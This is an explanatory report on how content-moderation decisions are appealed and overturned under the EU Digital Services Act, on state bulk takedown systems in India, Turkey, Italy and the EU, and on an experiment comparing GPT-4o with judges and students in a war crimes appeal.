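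Some of the vagueness in the database comes from its design. Platforms must file each decision under one of 17 categories, three of which are catch-alls. Ranucci and colleagues note that the catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms has sub-entries for nudity and age limits, which overlap with more specific categories. Any breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can truthfully choose either the specific category or the catch-all. They also had a language model sort the written rules of 31 services into the categories, but it agreed poorly with a human annotator, so the overlap in the official list is better evidence that the design causes vagueness.

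People who send notices also have a right to learn the decision and how to contest it. Without a decision, they have nothing to appeal against. *Rights without reach* (2025), by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested whether platforms respect this right. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 posts that its lawyers had judged very likely to be illegal. YouTube acknowledged every report but sent no decision on 48% of them in 2024 and 34% in 2025. TikTok sent no decision in 21% of cases.

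### Complaints to the platform

Under Article 20, users can complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows it was wrong, and may not rely on software alone to decide complaints.

A complaint is most useful when it adds information missing from the first decision, such as the patient's photograph. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeal tools did not let users add explanations or supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaching the Act and said it had already changed its reporting and appeal tools. HateAid found that YouTube had a complaint procedure for reported videos but not for reported comments, and that X did not let people complain when it rejected reports they had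 made under its house rules.

Of the 165 million decisions that users contested in the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed 30%, according to the European Commission.

The official reports that very large platforms had to publish in the European Commission's common format break down complaints by service for the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis, added up their complaint figures. The platforms disclosed outcomes for 45.3 million complaints, and they fully or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions, or 39.1%. Google Search reported a further 17.8 million complaints without outcomes. The reversal rate is higher than the earlier two-year average of 30%, but this does not show that moderation got worse, because the two figures cover different periods and different sets of services.

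Services differ widely in how often they reverse decisions that users complain about. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of them, Google Shopping 90.3% and Amazon 67.1%, while Snapchat reversed 11.8% and YouTube 9.6%.

A high share of successful complaints may mean that the first decisions were careless, that the second decisions were generous, or that the people who complained had unusually good cases. Comparing the number of complaints with the number of restrictions helps a little. For restrictions, the table counts the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules in the same half-year, which Trujillo and colleagues collected from the platforms' reports.

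| Service | Complaints decided | Share reversed | Complaints per 100 actions | Reversals per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% | 23 | 2.2 |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 12% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

TikTok granted nearly half of the complaints it received and YouTube granted a tenth, but the two reversed a similar share of their moderation actions. YouTube's users seem to complain about a far larger share of decisions, including many that YouTube considers correct.

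The ratios are rough, partly because some complaints concern earlier decisions or refusals to remove something. YouTube reports its actions against advertisements separately, and including them would lower its figures to 9 complaints and 0.9 reversals. TikTok's reversals would rise to 4.2 per 100 if the database's lower count of its actions were correct.

When platforms refused to remove posts that HateAid had reported, 24% of its complaints succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. The rate fell from 37.5% to 6% on Facebook and from a third to zero on Instagram. Facebook also answered faster. It took more than a week to answer half of the complaints in 2024, but less than three days to answer 94% of them in 2025. Meta relaxed its house rules on some political and religious content in January 2025, which may explain part of the drop, although a change in house rules does not make an illegal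 post legal.

HateAid chose the posts itself, and its own lawyers, not a court, judged them illegal. It does not present the results as representative.

### Suspensions for unfounded complaints

Article 23 lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Very large platforms did this 1,654,304 times in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for 1,516,915 of those suspensions. Platforms suspended only 438 senders of manifestly unfounded notices in the same period.

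The platform must first warn the person and weigh the same factors as for unfounded notices. YouTube would have had to do this more than 8,000 times a day. Readers cannot tell from the reported totals how YouTube did so, or whether its reversal rate was low because so many complaints were frivolous.

The rule is weak when applied to complaints because the platform judges objections to its own decisions. Suppose faulty software removes ten lawful videos by one person, who files ten complaints, and the reviewers repeat the software's mistake each time. The complaints will then all look unfounded, and the platform may stop reading them. The person could still go to a dispute body, unless it requires a completed complaint first. RTR describes the internal complaint as a necessary first step, but the wording of Article 21 seems to allow users to go directly to a dispute body.

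### What dispute bodies may review, and who pays

The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine bodies. National regulators certify them for up to five years and can revoke the certificates, which are valid throughout the EU. A body must be independent of platforms and users, and its staff's pay must not depend on who wins.

Users can choose any body that covers their platform, subject and language. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, covers six platforms and judges only whether they followed their house rules. It does not take cases about illegal content, copyright, impersonation or hacked accounts. User Rights, in Berlin, considers both law and house rules. RTR works only in German and the Hungarian body only in Hungarian. The patient in Lyon might choose ADR Point in Greece, which lists illegal speech among its subjects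 and French among its languages. This Greek organisation would then assess a French review under French defamation law.

The procedure usually costs the user little or nothing. If the body decides in the user's favor, the platform pays all the fees. A user who loses normally owes the platform nothing unless they acted in bad faith. RTR charges users only for clear abuse, while the Hungarian body asks for a small filing fee.

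Users choose the appeals body and platforms pay for it, so a body could attract more cases by ruling for users. Nobody seems to have tested for this bias by having a second body decide the same cases again. Funding can also raise the suspicion that a body favours a platform. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that Appeals Centre Europe started with a one-time grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. The centre says it is independent of Meta, and its many rulings against the company make favouritism hard to argue.

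### How a dispute proceeds

At RTR, the user fills in an online form and sends any missing documents. RTR then passes the case to the platform and asks for a detailed response. If the platform grants the user's request, the case ends. If it refuses, the user can reply, and RTR writes a non-binding decision only if the two sides still disagree.

Many cases end at the first exchange, an outcome User Rights calls an immediate remedy. According to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, 35.8% of cases completed in 2025 ended this way. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success. At the Slovak body, 16 of 165 concluded cases ended with an immediate remedy.

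Independent bodies have 90 days to decide a dispute, or 180 if it is very complex. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. RTR reports an average of 43 days, but only for cases in which it can reach the platform, and it had trouble getting platforms to cooperate in about 44% of admissible cases. HateAid filed 14 cases with RTR, and 13 of them had gone at least 90 days without a decision. ADROIT, in Malta, had decided none of its 11 cases. Of the 50 cases that HateAid filed with four bodies, 25 had no decision after 90 days, and seven of those had been open for more than 180 days.

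News posts lose most of their audience within days, so a ruling after 65 days matters less to their publishers than to people who have lost an account or a page that readers find through search.

### Default decisions

To review a removal, a dispute body needs to see the removed content. Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for it and waits 30 days. If the platform doesn't send it, the Centre can make a default decision, which goes in the user's favour without anyone judging the content.

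Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 counts more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre decided 10,285 cases, and 7,378 of them (72%) were default decisions. The next table breaks the cases down by type, with the number of account decisions estimated by subtracting the other types from the total.

| Dispute | Decisions | Content reviewed | Overturned on review |
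|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended accounts | About 5,200 | Under 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | Over 3,200 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| All cases | 10,285 | 2,907 | 59% |

Defaults are less common for content left up, because the centre can often view the post through the user's link. About 97% of decisions on suspended accounts were defaults. The centre asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. It says platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find it, and sometimes send only the text of the user's profile. Platforms also argue in some cases that repeated sharing of forbidden content falls outside Article 21. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

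Camille Hanson, who lost nearly a million followers in Portugal, could take her case to an independent body. Based on these figures, she would most likely receive a default decision, which neither clears her of the fraud accusation nor requires Meta to do anything. The centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

In its first report, in October 2025, Appeals Centre Europe complained that YouTube had sent it no content and that it had been able to decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. YouTube replied that the centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary for us to share the user data" and that YouTube had its own appeals system, according to the AFP story *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The privacy objection had some merit, because removed videos and account histories are personal data and the centre was less than a year into its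 work. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun sending content. YouTube still maintains that comments fall outside the DSA, which would explain why HateAid found no complaint procedure for them.

Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are negotiating best practices that might solve the problem with accounts. Meta has also referred the subject to its voluntary reviewer, the Oversight Board. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* notes that the Board will, for the first time, examine how the company disables accounts.

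### Whether platforms comply

Dispute bodies can't force platforms to follow their decisions. Platforms must engage with them in good faith, and Article 35 lists carrying out their decisions as one way the largest platforms can reduce systemic risks.

User Rights publishes the clearest figures on case outcomes. It counts a case as effective if the platform ends up treating the content as User Rights recommended. This includes immediate remedies, decisions that the platform carried out, and cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform from the start. By that measure, 64.9% of cases were effective in 2025. The rate was near 90% at TikTok and around 13% at Meta. A second measure, which counts only cases in which users got what they asked for, was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

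HateAid's smaller sample shows a similar pattern for User Rights. The body confirmed that the content was illegal in every case it closed, but platforms removed 73% of that content and left the rest online.

Appeals Centre Europe has much less information on compliance, because platforms rarely tell it what they did. Hong, a reporter for Courthouse News, wrote that by August 2025 Meta had implemented about 100 of the centre's reversals and TikTok roughly half. The centre's later report describes more than 1,000 disputes from three organisations that monitor hate speech, and the centre knows of only a handful in which the platform carried out its decision. After a Champions League match in March 2026, a non-profit submitted hundreds of racist Instagram comments, many comparing Black players to monkeys. The centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the posts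 remained online.

Other decisions do have an effect. In December 2025, a Czech photographer of artistic nudes filed a dispute after Facebook removed a picture even though the photographer had blurred the parts that Meta's rules forbid. Facebook restored the picture in March 2026 after the centre ruled for the photographer.

Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that independent bodies' decisions matter even though they don't bind platforms, because they push platforms to reconsider and together reveal patterns that regulators can use. Hughes runs one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on platforms agreeing to follow the decisions. A regulator that sees 20 rulings in a row on the same slur can ask why Meta's software keeps missing it.

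Platforms have a fair argument for refusing to follow some decisions by dispute bodies. The company wrote its own rules, and a body that interprets them differently does not necessarily interpret them better. This argument is weaker when the body has found a post illegal, and it doesn't apply to default decisions, where the platform never supplied the evidence that might have proved it right.

### Why overturn rates are not error rates

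Across all very large platforms, dispute bodies decided 7,770 cases in the second half of 2025 and ruled against the platform in 6,641, or 85.5%. Six months earlier the rate was 52%, in a smaller group of cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. User Rights reports that 84.4% of platform decisions did not stand. These figures don't show that platforms are wrong five times out of six.

Default decisions account for much of the high overturn rates. Counting Appeals Centre Europe's defaults as defeats for the platform raises the centre's overturn rate from 59% to 88%. If the centre had seen the content in every case, and had overturned the same share of each type of dispute as it did among the cases it reviewed, the rate would be about 47%, because most of the defaults concern suspended accounts and the centre upheld most of the suspensions it could examine. That estimate is also uncertain,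 since platforms may be more likely to hand over content when it supports them. User Rights found against the platform in 72.1% of the decisions to which it gave a full legal review. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, 66% of User Rights' decisions rested on missing information, and the user won nearly all of those. Defaults probably also explain most of the jump from 52% to 85.5%, since the Appeals Centre began to accept disputes about suspended accounts only in June 2025.

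The cases are also few. Users submitted about one dispute to an outside body for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Users who persist are likely to have better cases, more time or more at stake than the rest.

Who chooses to appeal can strongly affect the share of appeals that succeed, even at the first step, as an invented example shows. A platform removes a million posts, 3% of them wrongly. One in ten of the 30,000 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, which makes 3,000 justified appeals. Of the 970,000 users whose posts deserved removal, 1% also appeal, adding 9,700 unjustified ones. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, it reverses 24% of the removals appealed. If only 0.2% of the second group appealed, it would reverse 61%, with the same software, reviewers and error rate. The number of reversals would still be 3,000, which is a lower bound on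 the number of wrongful removals.

Organised complainants affect the overturn rate in the same way. Hate speech accounts for about two-thirds of the left-up content that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed. Many of those disputes came from the three monitoring organisations, which search for posts they believe break the rules, so the disputes are not a random sample. The centre overturned 70% of the hate speech decisions. Without those decisions, its overturn rate for left-up content drops from 63% to 48%.

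Marketplaces may reverse so many decisions partly because sellers win appeals by sending new evidence, such as a safety certificate. Appeals Centre Europe's findings concern platforms' own rules, so a post it thinks TikTok should have removed may still be legal.

### Going to court

The patient can sue the site at any point, even without a decision from a dispute body. A court can order the site to restore the review and, unlike the site or the dispute body, can hear witnesses about what happened in the surgery. If the patient wins, the dentist can still sue the patient, because the first case only settled what the site had to do.

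A reasoned decision from a dispute body may help the patient judge whether a lawsuit is worthwhile. Eder and colleagues suggest that clear reasons encourage users with strong cases to sue and discourage those with weak ones. A default decision contains no reasoning, so a user has little to take to a lawyer.

Gathering evidence is also difficult, particularly for people who reported something. To show that a platform knew about a post, they usually have to prove that they sent a notice. HateAid found that X's confirmation of receipt has no reference number and no details of the report. TikTok shows only the approximate age of a comment, such as "two weeks ago". Facebook and Instagram email a copy of the notice with its own number, which makes it much easier to prove. Finanzfluss, which won its case against Meta in Frankfurt, had a full-time employee to collect such material. Someone who has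 lost a single review usually has only a few screenshots, and the review is rarely worth the cost of a lawyer.

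## Courts and authorities that order removals in bulk

A person who sues a platform gets a judge and a hearing, but a person whose post the state wants removed often gets neither. The state may also want thousands of items removed at once. State removal orders are rare in the EU, where Facebook and Instagram together received 2,645 in the first half of 2025. Indian officials sent the same two services about 180,000 between March and July 2026.

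When an authority orders a removal, the platform no longer has to judge the content. The authority must instead find time to examine each item, or issue orders without looking closely. The table shows who requests removals and who decides on them in four legal systems, including Turkey, which has two main routes.

| System | Who asks | Who decides | What it covers | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
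| India, Sahyog portal | Ministries, state governments, police | The same authorities | Posts, accounts, pages | About 298,000 web addresses, March to July 2026 |
| Turkey, Article 8 | Mostly the regulator itself | The regulator's president | Whole websites | 196,570 domains in 2025 |
| Turkey, Article 8/A | The presidency, ministries, police units, private applicants | The regulator's president with a judge's approval, or a judge directly | News articles, posts, accounts, websites | Over 6,300 addresses in 2025 |
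| Italy, Piracy Shield | Holders of sports and film rights | The communications regulator | Domains and network addresses | 29,767 blocked in June 2025 |
| EU, terrorist content | National authorities | The same authorities | Specific posts and files | At least 349 orders by the end of 2023 |

### India's Sahyog portal

Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act sets out a formal procedure for blocking content. A committee examines the request, and an officer should notify the platform or the person responsible and consider the reply before ordering a block, except in emergencies (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

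Since October 2024, officials have had a quicker route, the home ministry's Sahyog portal. It relies on a different provision, Section 79(3)(b), under which a platform can lose its legal immunity for users' content if it ignores a government notice. According to the portal's manual for officials, obtained by the Indian news site The Wire, the official chooses a platform from a menu, enters one web address or uploads a batch, and selects reasons why the content is unlawful. Attaching evidence is optional. The platform can object, but the same official decides whether the objection is valid. If the platform doesn't respond within 36 hours, the official can demand an explanation, and 12 hours later can upload a police report against it.

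India's government added safeguards in October 2025. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025), senior officers must now authorise each notice and give reasons, and the authorities must review the notices periodically. In practice, the reasons can still contain very little detail. On 1 April 2026, police in Goa sent a one-page complaint about an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers. They accused the account of defaming prominent people, including Goa's chief minister, without citing a single post, and Meta blocked the account in India, according to The Wire.

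Meta has connected its systems to the portal. Dureja's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* summarises an Indian Express investigation which found that Meta now automatically removes what officials flag there, with no separate human review. The government's fact-checking unit called the investigation misleading (News On AIR, *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests*, 2026). But it confirmed that the connection exists and said that Meta had asked for it in 2025, according to the Indian fact-checking site Alt News (2026). A Delhi High Court record (2025) describes links to Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and more than 1,100 internet providers that were then in testing and production. The link therefore predates India's three-hour deadline of February 2026, though the deadline gives Meta a strong reason to rely on it. Users whose posts disappear see a notice that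 Meta's automated systems restricted the posts.

Because no one at Meta reviews the orders, the officials who send them are the only check. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for these officials. If 2% of the 298,000 addresses had pointed to lawful content, about 6,000 lawful items would have been removed in five months.

The counts are hard to compare. The Indian Express counted about 195,000 orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube from March to July 2026, or about 1,275 a day, against 2,312 orders to 19 platforms in the year to October 2025, or about six a day. This comparison exaggerates the growth, because the earlier count must have left out most requests. X told the Karnataka High Court that it alone received 29,118 government requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 91.49% of them, according to Thyagarajan, a court reporter. An order can list hundreds of items,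 but the government's count of 298,000 addresses works out at about one and a half per order, if it covers the same orders as the count of 195,000.

The government defends the volume as small for a country where Meta has about 600 million users. It calculated that they produce 78,703 items every 68 seconds and said that one of these could reasonably be unlawful (Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026)). That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the items officials chose were unlawful. The government also says that most of the content its cybercrime centre flagged in the past two years involved financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. But the centre sent only about 51,000 of the 298,000 addresses, or about 17%. State governments sent 82%, which the government's description doesn't cover.

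Many of the disputed removals involve political posts. Users reported losing posts that supported student protests or criticised the government's policy on ethanol in fuel, and opposition parties complained that Meta repeatedly took down their posts. Meta's notice to users doesn't include a copy of the order, the case number or the name of the authority. Meta says it generally tells users which authority was responsible for a legal restriction, but not in India, because of "legal obligations and regulatory considerations".

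This makes errors very hard to correct, since a user who doesn't know who sent the order can't ask that authority to withdraw it. Even when Meta agrees that a removal was unlawful, it asks the government for an unblocking order before restoring the content, The Wire reports, citing an article in The Hindu. Meta has quickly reversed some restrictions that attracted publicity. It restored a video with the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi after widespread criticism, and the technology ministry blamed an internal error at Meta. For a few hours, Meta also blocked a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi addressing students, then apologised for a technical glitch.

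Indian courts have so far backed the Sahyog portal. On 24 September 2025 a judge of the Karnataka High Court rejected X's argument that officials may order removals only under Section 69A, which includes safeguards. The judgment called the portal "an instrument of public good" (The Leaflet, *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal*). X appealed. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted that appeal and three related cases while it considered taking them over (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). In September the Bombay High Court adjourned its two cases indefinitely (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). The portal has kept running throughout the litigation.

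### Turkey's regulator and its judges

Turkey formally gives judges a larger role. The best figures come from the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), a Turkish group that campaigns and litigates against blocking, so it is not a neutral source. It counts only the blocks it can identify.

Turkey blocked 232,441 domains in 2025, according to the Freedom of Expression Association's *Domain Names, URLs, News Articles and Content Blocked from Access in 2025*. The president of the telecoms regulator, BTK, ordered 84.6% of the blocks under Article 8 of the internet law, Law No. 5651. Judges, prosecutors and courts ordered 1,156, or 0.5%. The government reports fewer blocked gambling sites that year than the association does, 84,585 compared with more than 153,500.

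BTK's president issued 196,518 separate decisions, about 540 a day. A dozen officials could have handled that volume at ten minutes per site, but the mistakes suggest that any review was brief. BTK blocked Zynga Poker, a game with no cash prizes, as illegal betting, and later lifted the block. It gave the same reason for blocking a site with statistics about the video game League of Legends, and for blocking netlify.app, a domain under which many unrelated developers host their websites. The national lottery administration blocked a domain that belongs to Amazon's live video service, which cut off streams on other companies' platforms, including Kick. Whether BTK uses software to choose the sites is unknown.

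Article 8/A covers national security, public order and similar grounds. The presidency or a ministry can ask BTK's president to order an urgent removal. BTK must submit the order to a criminal judge within 24 hours, and the judge must rule within another 48. Judges can also issue such orders directly. In 2025 they made 179 decisions covering more than 6,300 addresses, about 35 per decision, according to the association's *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*. After police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, on 19 March 2025, judges blocked 985 accounts on X, with about 25.8 million followers in total, by the end of April. In August a judge in Edirne used the national security provision to block 327 items about a businessman, although the request concerned privacy and personal reputation. The blocked items included alerts published by the Council of Europe.

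Speakers often don't receive the decision. BTK forwards the blocking notice to news sites without the judge's ruling, so the sites have to request the ruling from the court before they can object. X hides the accounts in Turkey but doesn't pass the rulings on to their owners. Lower courts reject nearly all objections.

The Constitutional Court can find that a block violated free expression, but it is slow and judges don't always follow it. In November 2023 it ruled for the applicants in *Abdullah Kaya and Others*, which joined 503 cases, the oldest from 2014. The cases concerned 392 decisions under Article 9, a provision on personal reputation that the court has since annulled. The judges who had issued the blocks were supposed to rehear the cases, and the association, one of the applicants, tracked what happened.

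| Where the judges sit | Decisions to rehear | Reheard |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | 232 | 43 (19%) |
| Ankara | 72 | 60 (83%) |
| Other cities | 88 | 70 (80%) |

Judges reheard none of the cases that began with a request from President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. All of these cases came from Istanbul, so it is hard to tell how much this was due to the city's courts and how much to who made the request. Some judges who reheard other cases unblocked the successful applicant's article but left the other articles in the same decision blocked.

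After Article 9 ended in October 2024, politicians and companies moved their reputation claims to Article 8/A and to the civil courts, which blocked hundreds of addresses in 2025 after hearing only the applicant, according to the association's *Conclusion and General Assessment*. Appeal courts in Antalya and Istanbul overturned some of these orders, but only after weeks or months.

### Italy's Piracy Shield

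Pirate streams of football matches move quickly from one address to another, and a match is worth little once it is over, so an ordinary court order against a list of addresses comes too late. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, issues dynamic injunctions, which also cover addresses that a pirate service will use in future. Rights holders enter new addresses in a system called Piracy Shield, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). AGCOM approves the injunction, but in practice rights holders decide which addresses are blocked.

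The errors result mainly from blocking network (IP) addresses, which many unrelated websites can share because they use the same hosting company. If a pirate stream shares an address with 200 lawful sites, acting on a correct report about the stream also blocks all 200.

Researchers reconstructed the block list of Italy's Piracy Shield from leaked data. In June 2025 the system was blocking 10,918 IP addresses and 18,849 domains, and the researchers confirmed that more than 500 of the blocked websites had nothing to do with streaming, according to Piracy Monitor's *Italy*. Thousands of such sites were affected over time. *An Italian case study* (2025), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that the system has also disrupted Google Drive.

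The owner of a site blocked this way may not know why it is unreachable. The block looks like a technical fault to visitors, and the Italian branch of the Internet Society, ISOC Italy (2026), wants providers to display a clear message instead. Browsers and address servers have an experimental way to do this. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield* reports that one victim of a wrongful block asked AGCOM for the data about it, and the regulator refused because "interested parties" objected. The researchers recorded addresses being removed from the list as well as added, so corrections happen, but an owner has to notice the problem before asking for one.

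Spain has had similar trouble with lawful sites that share addresses at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the web. France has drawn fewer complaints, probably because it blocks each address only for a set time. Italy's system has expanded to cover films and television. In January 2026, AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14 million, according to Piracy Monitor.

### The EU's terrorist content orders

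The EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content gives officials comparable power but adds several checks. When an authority orders a platform in another member state to remove something, it must send a copy of the order to the authority there. The second authority then has 72 hours to examine whether the order seriously or manifestly violates the regulation or fundamental rights. If it finds such a violation, the order lapses and the platform has to restore the content. The platform must also tell the person who posted the content, although the authority that issued the order can forbid this for six weeks and extend the ban once. That person can challenge the order in court.

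Platforms must keep the removed material for six months, in case a court or authority reverses the decision. This would protect war footage that nobody else had saved, at least temporarily. The Sahyog procedure gives Indian users no comparable guarantee.

The European system still has no hearing before removal, and the order can come from an administrative body instead of a judge. The system has also handled few cases. An authority that receives a handful of foreign orders a week can study each one within the 72 hours allowed, but at 1,275 orders a day the check would be little more than a formality.

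### Orders that cover copies

An order against one post does little if fifty people have reposted it. Courts can extend an order to the copies. A single judgment can then lead to the removal of thousands of posts that no judge has seen.

In the leading European case, a Facebook user shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, and called her, among other things, a corrupt oaf. Austrian courts found the comment unlawful, and the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide how far the order against Facebook could reach. On 3 October 2019 it ruled that a national court may order a platform to remove identical posts, whoever publishes them. The order may also cover posts with equivalent content, but only if it specifies what makes them equivalent, so that the platform can use automated search tools and doesn't have to make its own assessment. EU law doesn't prevent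 the national court from applying the order worldwide, as long as this respects international law.

The condition about the platform's own assessment is meant to leave legal judgments to the courts. It works well when somebody repeats an insult exactly and means it, but less well for quotations. Suppose a court finds the accusation against the dentist in Lyon false and orders the review site to remove every post which says that this dentist reuses needles. Software finds 40 posts with those words. In 25 of them a patient repeats the accusation, in ten somebody discusses the court case, and in five a patient says the accusation is untrue. If the site removes all 40, 15 removals are wrongful and precision is about 63%, even though the court decided the original case correctly. To spare the 15, the site would need to read the posts in context, which is the independent assessment that the Court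 wanted to avoid.

Brazil has developed a similar rule. During the 2022 election, its electoral court let the court's president extend a full-court ruling against a piece of disinformation to other posts with identical content, but the president still had to list their addresses. In June 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed platforms' immunity and applied the idea to social networks generally. Once a court has found a post offensive, networks must remove identical copies when notified, without a new court decision. The notice can come from the person concerned, so the network has to judge for itself whether the copy is identical.

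Turkey's version is the broadest. Under a law passed in April 2026, whose new duties were due to take effect on 1 November, the largest social networks must take all necessary measures to prevent users from republishing content removed or blocked by a decision under the internet law (Digital Policy Alert). They also have one hour to carry out urgent orders under Article 8/A. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and the authorities can slow a network's connection by up to 90%. Networks will probably use upload filters to prevent republication, because no other method would catch copies in time. Those filters would also stop a journalist from republishing a blocked article to criticise the block.

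Such orders multiply mistakes as a wrong entry in an image bank does. A platform can delete its own entry, but it needs the authority's permission to ignore an order. When a higher court overturns the original decision, somebody must also make the software unblock the copies. The Turkish rehearings, which unblocked one applicant's article and left the others blocked, show how easily that step can fail.

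### Whether courts use AI

There is no documented case of a court in these systems using AI to sort or draft removal cases. The Freedom of Expression Association uses the term "judicial automation" for judges in Turkey routinely approving the executive's requests, not for software deciding them. The documented automation is in the portals that transmit requests before the decision and the platforms that carry them out afterward.

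Courts have introduced such tools for other work. The local court in Frankfurt has tested a program that assembles text for judgments in flight-delay claims, and since December 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court has had a generative AI tool for drafting summaries and reports. The Brazilian court also hears disputes about online content, so its staff could use the tool for them, but there seems to be no public record that they have. Courts seldom disclose what software they used in a particular case, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that no court has used such tools in these disputes.

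### Judges, speed and overblocking

The usual argument for sending removal orders through a court is that a judge is independent of whoever wants the content removed. This matters especially in India, where the same authority makes the request, decides it and rules on objections. *Can State Take Down Your Post Without Hearing?* (Unnikrishnan, 2026) argues for hearing the speaker. It begins with Molitics, a digital news platform that had to go to the Delhi High Court after its Facebook page became unavailable throughout India on 29 March 2026.

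The volume is a weaker objection to review by judges than it seems. If a judge spent 20 minutes on each of the 298,000 Indian addresses, the work would take about 99,000 hours and occupy 124 judges full time for the five months. If judges saw only the cases in which the speaker objected, and one speaker in twenty did, six judges would be enough. But speakers can object only if somebody tells them about the order and who issued it.

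The need for speed is a better objection to hearing the speaker before blocking a post. In July 2025, members of an Indian parliamentary committee pressed for a shorter deadline because faked and intimate images can spread within hours and do irreparable harm, ThePrint reports. No ordinary court could hear both sides in that time. This justifies blocking intimate images first and hearing the speaker afterwards, and India now sets a separate two-hour limit for them. The argument is much less persuasive for criticism of fuel policy, yet a platform still has only three hours to carry out a government order against such a post.

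Review by a judge has not been a sufficient safeguard in Turkey either, even though the procedure is close to what a careful designer might propose. Under Article 8/A, BTK can act at once and a judge reviews the order within days. The association found that none of the 1,388 decisions made between 2020 and the end of 2025 applied the Constitutional Court's test, which limits such blocks to content that is unlawful on its face. These figures cover only decisions that imposed a block, so they don't include requests that judges refused. Publishing the refusals would help outsiders see whether the review has any effect. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the requests are well founded, but the Edirne decision makes that hard to believe.

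A judge who hears only one side also has little more information than the official who made the request. In September 2026 the Karnataka High Court set aside an order requiring a financial technology journalist, Arti Singh, and her news site to take down allegedly defamatory content. The trial court had issued it without hearing them or giving reasons (Gangajaliwale, 2026, *Karnataka High Court Sets Aside 'Unreasoned' Ex-Parte Takedown Order*). Singh could appeal because the order named her and she knew which court had issued it, unlike an Instagram user who receives a generic notice.

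Blocks that expire would limit the damage from a hurried or one-sided decision. A pirate stream of a football match needs blocking only during the match, so a system that unblocked every address when the match ended would prevent nearly as much piracy and restore access to lawful sites the same evening. For other content, an urgent order could expire after a few days unless a judge confirmed it after hearing from the speaker. The authority would then have to justify keeping the content down, whereas in India and Turkey the speaker has to find out who ordered the removal and persuade them to undo it.

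## How AI compares with human judges

A judge may be more independent than the official who wants a post removed, but won't necessarily apply the law more accurately than software would. Researchers have tested this by giving judges and language models the same case. None of these experiments involved online speech, so they apply to removal requests only by analogy.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students. Each participant acted as an appeal judge at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and had to uphold or reverse a man's conviction for aiding and abetting war crimes. The main legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

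Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received an earlier appeal ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. The others received a ruling that it was necessary, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped run a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The earlier ruling was legally relevant but not binding, and the experimenters considered the defendant's attitude irrelevant.

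Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model when they began, each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment was too long for it to read at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the earlier ruling. The table shows the share of each group that upheld the conviction, calculated from the published differences between the groups.

| Earlier ruling supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
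|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Remorseful | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unrepentant | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Remorseful | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unrepentant | 88% | 61% | 72% |

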